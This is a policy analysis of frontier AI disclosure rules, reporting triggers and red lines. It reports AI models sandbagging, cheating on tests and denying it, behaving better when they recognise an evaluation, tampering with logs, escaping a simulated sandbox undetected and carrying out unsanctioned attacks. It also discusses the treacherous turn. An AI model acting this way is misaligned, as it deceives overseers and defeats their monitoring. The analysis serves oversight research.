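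Now suppose the law requires developers to publish whatever they find, and they all obey. A silent developer must be one that hasn't tested, so the customer no longer suspects it of hiding anything and pays $60 million. A developer that tests will get $90 million, $60 million or $30 million, which also averages $60 million. Testing no longer brings any expected gain, so if it costs anything, the developer is better off not testing.

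One argument is that a law requiring companies to publish test results must also require a minimum amount of testing. SB 53 does this only weakly. A large developer must write a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must then follow it, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company could write an undemanding one, comply with it fully and have little to report. Delaney and colleagues would at least require companies to explain why they left out any recommended kind of evidence, so that readers could tell whether there was a reason for the omission.

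Stricter enforcement of the duty to publish would not solve this problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) presents a model in which stricter enforcement makes firms hide fewer results but also search for less information, and in which the best policy may tolerate some hiding.

How much a disclosure reveals also depends on the choice of test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Larkfield, for example, would rather report that its model had stayed below some threshold than that it had broken into eight out of ten networks. A minimum requirement should therefore specify the tests and require developers to report the scores, though outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe those scores.

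A disclosure law is unlikely to stop frontier developers from testing their models' programming and hacking ability, because they need the results to improve and sell their products. Tests of whether a model deceives its monitors have less commercial value and can produce embarrassing results, so a legal minimum is probably most important for these tests.

### Release, internal use or the calendar

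Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it on April 7, so a disclosure duty that begins at first internal use would have applied 42 days earlier than one that begins at announcement. The table compares when the first disclosure would have been due under different rules. It treats April 7, when Anthropic also gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as the release date.

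| Rule | First disclosure due | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | By February 24 | 0 |
| Government access 30 days before release | March 8 | 12 |
| Within 14 days of a major increase in risk | March 10 | 14 |
| At release | April 7 | 42 |
| Every 90 days | February 24 to May 25, depending on the cycle | 0 to 90 |

Release is a convenient trigger because it is easy to identify and companies already publish system cards then. But a model can be dangerous much earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's intentions. A report triggered by release would come too late to warn of these dangers, and would never come for a model that the company doesn't release. The 30 days of government access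 have the same problems, because the framework counts them back from release.

Reports tied to release may also be worse, because companies are usually in a great hurry to launch and staff will be under pressure to finish the reports quickly. People may start to assume that a model poses no risk until it is released. And if the required assessment is unpleasant enough, a company might not release its best model, which would leave outsiders knowing even less.

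Stix and colleagues recommend that developers prepare a system card before deploying a model internally and share it with selected staff and government agencies. This could warn the government before internal use began. However, engineers often keep training a model while they use it, so internal deployment has no clear starting date and it is hard to say which version needs a new card. The time pressure would be even greater, because the company's own research would be delayed until the card was finished. Companies would also resist announcing models they had not yet decided to sell, although confidential filing would reduce that resistance.

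A quarterly report doesn't hold up a launch or a research project, and a regulator can easily check whether it has arrived, but the information can come late. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before its announcement. If that period had begun at a random point in a strict 90-day reporting cycle, Cal OES would have had a 47% chance (42/90) of receiving a summary during it. Outsiders can't check what Cal OES received, because the summaries are confidential.

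Reporting on a fixed schedule means judging a later model by evidence about an earlier one. This is reasonable if progress is fairly steady and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company might train in the next six months. If automated research led to several generations of models in one quarter, the last report would provide very little information about the model in use.

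Charnock and colleagues ask for a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues define the triggering change more precisely. A company would have to update its report within 14 days if a model's means, motive or opportunity to do harm had grown enough to undermine the previous argument that the model was safe. A large jump in ability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation.

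The company would still decide whether a change was significant, and it could decide wrongly or late. But the quarterly deadline would limit how long this could delay a report, so the combination seems better than any of the triggers alone.

### The costs of disclosure

Disclosing that a model is unusually capable can make theft more likely, because thieves learn that it is worth stealing. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal models a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage, including by states, and think current security is probably inadequate. Even METR, which wants more openness, accepts that keeping a model secret gives some protection. That protection is probably modest against a state that already watches the leading companies.

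Attackers could also learn from a capability report that a new kind of attack is possible, and rivals could learn which research methods work. If a report shows that one company is far ahead, its competitors may spend less time on safety to catch up. But secrecy can encourage racing too, because companies that can't see each other's progress may assume they are behind. It is not clear which effect is stronger.

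Tiered disclosure reduces the drawbacks of disclosure by giving each audience only the detail it needs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), say developers should protect the information they share with the same high-level security experts recommend they use internally. They also ask whether governments should receive reports at different times from other developers and outside experts.

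Larkfield could tell the public that it was using a model much better at hacking than any it had released. It would tell the regulator that the model had broken into eight of ten test networks, and describe the safeguards in place. An outside tester would get access to the model and its logs under a confidentiality agreement. Following Delaney and colleagues, Larkfield would describe its defences against disloyal employees in a separate confidential annex, because such an employee could exploit the details. It could publish more a few months later, once software makers had fixed the flaws the model had found.

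Tiered disclosure handles sensitive details fairly well, but it demands more of the regulator. An office that holds several developers' secrets becomes a target itself, and its staff must understand what they read. SB 53 limits who may see the internal-use summaries but does not require any of those people to have technical expertise. Confidentiality also makes it hard for the public to tell whether the regulator has ignored a warning.

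The federal framework goes further by keeping its rules secret as well as its results. Semafor's commentary defends this partly because the government gets early notice of abilities useful for cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private. This is a good reason to withhold a particular model's results, but a weaker one for withholding the procedure. The commentary concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods. The government could publish the general areas it tests, how long testing takes and who can object to a release without revealing what any model can do.

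## How companies and models can hide capability

A model may be able to do more under other conditions than it did in a test, so a regulator should read its score as a lower bound on its ability. How close the score comes to the model's full ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Testers choose how to word the task, which tools to supply, how much computing power to use and how many attempts to allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, a key factor in AI progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

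A score can also be too high, so it is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model got it by doing the task. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### One model, two budgets

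Suppose Larkfield has agreed to suspend internal use of a new model if it breaks into more than half of the ten company networks in a test. Each attempt on a network has a 20% chance of success, independent of the other attempts.

If Larkfield allows one attempt per network, the model gets into two on average, and the chance that it crosses the line by getting into six or more is under 1%. If Larkfield allows five attempts, the chance of getting into any one network rises to 67% (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). The model then gets into almost seven on average, and the chance that it crosses the line is about 80%. At $100 an attempt, the test costs at most $1,000 with one attempt per network and $5,000 with five, a difference that a criminal group could easily afford.

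Extra attempts help less when the failures have a common cause. A model that always gets into two of the networks and never into the other eight also succeeds 20% of the time, but it would still get into only two after a hundred attempts. Testers can tell these cases apart by raising the budget until the score stops rising, but a regulator who receives the score without the budget can't.

### Four causes of a low score

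A score can understate a model's ability because the testers tried too little, because the company published selectively, because the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or because it detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published safety frameworks and found a commitment to eliciting a model's full capabilities in only seven. The other five include those of xAI and Magic, which METR also singles out for relying heavily on benchmark scores. Weak elicitation distorts this kind of evidence most directly.

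Safety training can also hide a model's ability, since a model that refuses to answer questions about weapons will score badly however much it knows. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusal or sandbagging, and to repeat tests with varied prompts. AISI avoided part of the problem in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by switching off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them.

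A company can hide a capability without lying by publishing only some of its test results. Larkfield could run the five-attempt test three times and publish only the lowest score. Each run has an 80% chance of crossing the line, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three stays below it.

Outsiders rarely see unpublished runs, so the evidence on selective reporting consists mostly of gaps in what companies publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It looked for five indicators, such as whether qualified outsiders can read the raw text and how much harmful behaviour escapes the company's monitors. No company reported all five, but each was reported by at least one company, so all five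 can be measured. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the narrower criticism that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure for how often recognising a test influenced the model's choices, but little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Neither gap proves that a company hid bad news, and companies do sometimes publish it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude from this that reputational pressure may not be enough.

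Sandbagging is harder to study because researchers need to know what the model could have done. One way around this is to cause it deliberately. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about hazardous knowledge under instructions that reward wrong answers. A separate monitor reads the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and tries to detect the influence of those instructions. The study compared 12 models on this and five other tests to see whether models that can control what they write are also harder to monitor. The relationship varied with the test and the kind of control. An experiment like this can show whether sandbagging would be visible, but not how often models do it without such instructions.

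Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A tester who relies on the model's own account can miss both cheating, which raises a score, and sandbagging, which lowers it.

### When a model recognises a test

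Since early 2025, models have become far more likely to mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly American levels within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). These figures come from different tests and don't form a single trend line, but test recognition is clearly rising.

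Mentioning a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, so Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of a test changed models' behavior. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether that awareness had shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema, the judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

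Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

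peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler intervention. The task was a honeypot, which gives an agent an obvious opportunity to cheat, and peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The comparison took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an almost fivefold drop from one added sentence is hard to dismiss.

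Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. This fits peralice's finding, since the added line also described what the benchmark measured.

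Most of these studies measure misbehaviour rather than ability. They make it plausible that a model could recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and hold back, but they don't show how often that happens or how much it would lower a score.

### Less reasoning on the page

If a model did hold back on purpose, its chain of thought might be the best place to look for evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described monitoring it as promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect such monitoring. In an encouraging early result, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning contained.

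By December, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), sets out the main figures.

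AISI tested how much models can do without writing down any working. It gave them maths problems and estimated how long a strong competition student would need for each. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

AISI also explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The result applies to models given this instruction, and AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

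In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

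OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, tracked two indirect measures of monitorability through the stages of building a model. The first is how much the model can do without a chain of thought, which increases as the model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. The second is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models. The study calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

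Predicting text better is a large part of what makes a model more capable. If it also makes the model's chain of thought harder to monitor, a company could unintentionally lose the ability to monitor its models through ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on every frontier developer to publish how perplexity and monitorability have moved together in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

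The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers first made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, and the extra training then improved monitorability in all three. It is uncertain whether the method would help as much with a frontier model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

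This affects any rule that takes effect only when someone observes a warning sign. Suppose a developer's agents break their limits 100 times a year and its monitors catch 90 of those breaches. If breaches rise to 150 the next year and the monitors catch only half, the company will report 75. A regulator who counts reports would see a 17% fall, even though breaches rose by 50%. A fall in reports is reassuring only if someone has checked that the monitors work as well as before, so the regulator needs regular figures on monitorability as well as on incidents.

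### Whether the warning signs will dry up

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this problem the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals. It behaves well while it is weak, because the developers would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and acts on its own goals only when they can no longer stop it.

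The argument assumes that the system has such goals, can tell when misbehaviour would have consequences, and can behave well for as long as necessary. If all three hold, a clumsy system will produce more warning signs than a skilled one. A fall in failures could then mean that the system has become either safer or better at hiding.

A small calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes its tests. If the tests expose 90% of dangerous models, the chance that a model with a clean record is dangerous is

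(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%

The result changes quickly if dangerous models are better at hiding.

| Share of dangerous models that the tests expose | Chance that a model with a clean record is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 0% | 20% |

With the weak tests in the third row, a clean record lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only slightly, from 20% to about 17%. Clean results on ten independent tests, each able to expose 20% of dangerous models, would lower it to 2.6%. But if the model recognises all ten from the same clue, they provide no more evidence than one test, and the estimate stays at about 17%.

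One reply is that AI systems are likely to hide their behavior badly before they learn to do it well. The incidents of 2026 look like this early stage, with agents leaving notes for one another on a company server and filling a public wiki with thousands of strange posts. The number of interactions also makes detection easier, because a system that conceals 99% of 10,000 forbidden actions still leaves 100 for someone to find.

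So far, signs of misbehavior have persisted as models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated hacking tests with the model's cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. On this evidence, Astra misbehaves more visibly than the older models, even though it is harder to monitor.

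Developers train against the failures they can see, and a model can satisfy that training either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving where nobody looks. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought pushes models to hide bad intentions without changing the underlying behaviour. This can also happen by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists leakage of a model's reasoning into the grading as one possible cause.

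Fable 5.2 may be a mild example. It cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and at first seemed almost unbelievably honest. But it had misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that mattered, and it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but is better at avoiding recognisable traps.

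The reply is right about 2026, and it is a good reason to take early failures seriously while they are still easy to see. It is much less reassuring about later years, because the period of clumsy failures helps only if developers use it to find causes, which OpenAI failed to do in May. The evidence for the reply is also limited, and mostly concerns models taking shortcuts on tasks, which is very different from the lasting hidden goal in Bostrom's argument. A simple precaution is to keep some monitors and tests out of training. If those also show fewer failures, the improvement is more likely to be real.

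### Outside testers, internal access and logs

Independent testing works best against weak elicitation and selective reporting. An outside tester can choose a larger budget than the company did and publish a result that the company would have left out, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. It is less effective against a model that holds back, because the model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as an internal one.

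Testing dangerous abilities carries its own risks. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own agents acted against real people in the summer of 2026. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. A governance system that depends on one or two expert testers can lose some of its most important tests for weeks.

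Access to internal models would let testers start earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) argues that risks are now emerging during development itself, which makes early testing more important. Access could also let testers examine the raw chain of thought and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Davies and Bearman would also give outsiders details of the model's architecture, so that they could judge whether the model still has to use its chain of thought for hard problems. Companies reasonably object that rivals could train their own models on the raw chain of thought, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Tiered disclosure, in which only qualified testers see the raw text, can meet both objections.

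Inside access could also help make tests harder for models to recognize, if it included data from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations, removing details that identify the users, and having a new model continue them. These tests look realistic because most of the text comes from actual use. Outsiders don't have those conversations, so OpenAI researchers also tried the method on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They cautioned that older public conversations may not reveal the same problems as current private ones.

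*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking whether a model can tell tests from real use requires data from real use. Even perfect access to past conversations would not be enough for the most serious dangers, such as a chance for the model to escape human control for good, because there should be no past examples to replay.

Investigators can also search retained logs again when they have a better question, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. If companies had to log every run of a dangerous-capability test, with its tools, budget and number of attempts, before they knew the result, the logs would expose selective reporting. For example, an auditor would find the other two scores if Larkfield published only the lowest of three.

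A log cannot contain reasoning that the model never wrote down, so logs of models like GPT-6 Astra will explain less about why an agent acted. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) treats this as both a technical and a legal problem, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Agents may also tamper with logs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter logs of their own activity, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning. Developers should therefore store logs where agents cannot edit them, and keep a copy that the company cannot quietly edit either.

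## How to set a threshold before it is reached

Even with honest testing and complete logs, someone has to decide which results call for action. They can do this when a result arrives, or beforehand, by writing the answer down as a red line. Red lines for AI are often if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated capability appears.

### The case for deciding early

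People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, makes this argument in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is an AI model that could guide a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon. If the commitment is to put serious safeguards in place once such a model exists, people who expect one soon can expect the safeguards soon, while people who think it will never exist can expect to do little more than some testing.

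Suppose one legislator puts the chance of a dangerous AI model within two years at 60%, a sceptical colleague puts it at 2%, and the safeguards would cost $500 million. The sceptic would consider a bill that required the safeguards now almost certainly a waste of $500 million. If the bill instead required them only once a model had passed a defined test, the sceptic would expect to spend $10 million (2% of $500 million) plus the cost of testing. The two legislators would still have to agree on the test and the safeguards, but those are narrower questions than when AI will become dangerous.

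Deciding early also helps because a developer has more reason to reject a threshold once its own model has crossed it. Suppose five developers are equally likely to be the first to cross a line, and the suspension that follows will cost the first one $600 million. Before anyone knows who it will be, each expects to lose $120 million. Once Larkfield's model has crossed the line, Larkfield faces the whole $600 million, so it would no longer sign an agreement that it might have accepted a year earlier. An existing promise helps only if breaking it would cost Larkfield more than keeping it. Promises in a company's own safety policy are weak in this respect because the company can usually rewrite them.

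### Smoke and fire alarms

Groups can be slow to react to a danger that every member can see. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

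*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) used this experiment to argue that people would be slow to act on AI. Nobody in the room wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees that they look calm too. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, but it creates common knowledge because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

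Yudkowsky expects no such moment before artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), because people can explain away every sign of it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had made great progress or that chess was easier than they had thought. The public also cannot rely on experts to see a breakthrough coming. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

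The researcher Katja Grace (2021) replied that even fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm also rang. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually. One person asks about a smell, another goes to look, somebody risks embarrassment by calling it a fire, and eventually the group is persuaded. Her examples include the ozone hole and early genetic engineering, where a few worried scientists started the discussion and no single event settled it.

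Parts of the 2026 record support each of them. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking test even after finding the agents' message board, much like people who stay seated as a room fills with smoke. OpenAI tightened its rules and asked for a stronger law after the Hugging Face break-in, much as Grace's account would predict, but the damage had already been done. Gradual concern is enough only if it grows faster than the danger, and Grace herself doubts that the usual process is adequate for AI.

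The two essays agree more than they seem to about what to do. Grace points out that people built fire alarms and decided in advance what everyone should do when they ring. People don't look frightened when they write a cautious rule long before an emergency, or when they later obey it, because they are only following the rule. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, pausing is the default, so an engineer who stops an expensive run no longer has to defend a personal hunch. The threshold and the response also have to be public to create common knowledge outside the company.

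### Lines in the wrong place

The main objection to setting red lines early is that people know least then. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. A law that set a red line at that level would have blocked years of models that now look harmless. A badly placed line can also miss the real danger, and officials may then assume that models are safe because none has crossed it.

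Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, admits that his proposed lines are educated guesses. He argues for drawing them anyway, because developers don't wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before building larger systems, and a thorough study of every line could take years.

He limits the guesswork by setting criteria. A capability deserves a red line only if there is a plausible account of how it could cause enormous harm. As a rough guide, he looks for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place, since a developer could adopt easy ones immediately. Finally, the capability should be one that might appear fairly soon and that somebody could test for.

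Karnofsky's six candidates, published in December 2024, include helping novices make weapons of mass destruction, finding valuable software flaws much faster, and automating AI research. The list has aged fairly well. Less than fifteen months later, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview, which could find valuable software flaws without help. But all six are abilities, and the warning that OpenAI's staff missed in May 2026 was something its agents did. Even a well-chosen list of abilities doesn't cover what to do about an agent that gets onto the internet when it should have no connection.

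### What a trigger can measure

Laws and proposals use at least five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it fires | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to build the model | Before or during training | Train just below the line, or get the same ability with less training |
| Revenue | Size of the company | The year after the money comes in | Delay sales or keep the model in-house |
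| Measured capability | Performance on a test | When someone runs the test | Test weakly or report selectively |
| Observed behaviour | What the model did | When someone notices | Monitor less, or read the definition narrowly |
| Realised harm | Injury or damage | After the harm | Dispute the cause |

Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. Its advantage as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that even capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a step further removed, so it should not directly decide high-stakes questions. A sensible use is as a first filter, one of the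 functions that Heim and Koessler (2024) discuss in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers above the compute threshold would have to run the expensive tests, and the results would determine whether any of them had to stop.

Revenue has even less to do with danger. A revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March counts as large only from January 2028. Splitting the company wouldn't keep it below the line, because the law includes affiliates' revenue. The more serious gap is that a well-funded developer could stay below the line for years by using its best model for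 its own research and selling very little.

**Measured capability** is a more direct sign of danger, provided the test is hard enough. Karnofsky notes that most tests are much easier than the task people worry about. A model that fails a chemistry quiz probably can't guide an amateur through making a weapon, but passing the quiz doesn't show that it can. He would pair each red line with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the real thing. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way to show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Tests that are easier to run can still rule the ability out if they cover something a model must be able to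 do before it can pass the limit eval. All these tests rely on testers bringing out the model's full ability, which they often fail to do.

A threshold based on observed behaviour, such as a model gaining internet access from a closed environment, can trigger a response even if nobody thought of the right test. But a developer with poor monitoring will report few crossings, so this kind of threshold also needs a duty to monitor.

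Realised harm is usually the easiest to establish, although a developer can still argue that something else caused it. It works well enough as a signal to start an investigation or pay compensation, but it comes too late as a signal to stop if the harm is irreversible.

### Just below the compute line

A common rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

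Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is 1% below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If this is Larkfield's largest model and the company never intended to use more compute, Larkfield isn't a frontier developer under SB 53. But it would have little room left, because the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Training on 30 trillion tokens instead would bring the total to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, leaving ten times as much room for later training but probably slightly reducing performance.

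A model trained with just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations is almost ten times over the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the end of 2024, while no known model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU threshold is also harder to avoid, because crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models that fall below it.

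A developer can also stay below the threshold by getting more capability out of each operation. In **distillation**, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can save up to about 90% of the training compute. Larkfield could then use 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a student that performs like a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The student would probably not count as a frontier model in California. Even if Larkfield had trained the teacher and so counted as a frontier developer, SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report incidents involving the student. If another company had trained the teacher, Larkfield might have no duties.

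The tenfold figure is an upper estimate. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones. Most of this evidence comes from research that was not meant to measure compute savings, so the estimates are rough. The EU also closes part of the gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

Neither law counts the computing power a model uses after training, when it works on a task. A model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more computing when the model is used can usually compensate for 100 times less computing in training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might then match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, at least on some tasks.

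If a normal answer costs one cent, the boosted answer costs between $1 and $10. A company could hardly afford that for hundreds of millions of free users, but a criminal who needs one successful break-in could. A compute threshold is therefore least reliable for rare, deliberate misuse, which is the kind of use regulators fear.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for these savings, for example by assuming a saving of up to tenfold when they assess a distilled model. The adjusted number would track ability more closely but lose much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive. A regulator would have to know how the developer built the model and how heavily people use it, and usage can change after release.

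### How much margin to leave

A developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will act too late, because tests take place at intervals and safeguards take time to put in place. Karnofsky's primer recommends a buffer, so that the developer starts responding when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. Under some simple assumptions, the developer can calculate how large the buffer should be.

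Let capability double every *d* months, let *t* be the number of months between tests, and let *r* be the number of months a response takes. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and passes. The next test, *t* months later, finds it above the trigger, and the safeguards are ready *r* months after that. Capability has meanwhile grown for *t* + *r* months, which multiplies it by 2<sup>(*t*+*r*)/*d*</sup>. For the model to stay within the dangerous level until the safeguards are ready, the trigger must sit no higher than this fraction of that level:

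2<sup>−(*t*+*r*)/*d*</sup>

If capability doubles every three months, tests are three months apart and a response takes six weeks, capability can grow for 4.5 months after a test that falls just short of the trigger before the response is complete. That is 1.5 doublings, so the trigger belongs at 2^−1.5, or about 35%, of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Response time | Trigger, as share of dangerous level |
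|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 35% |
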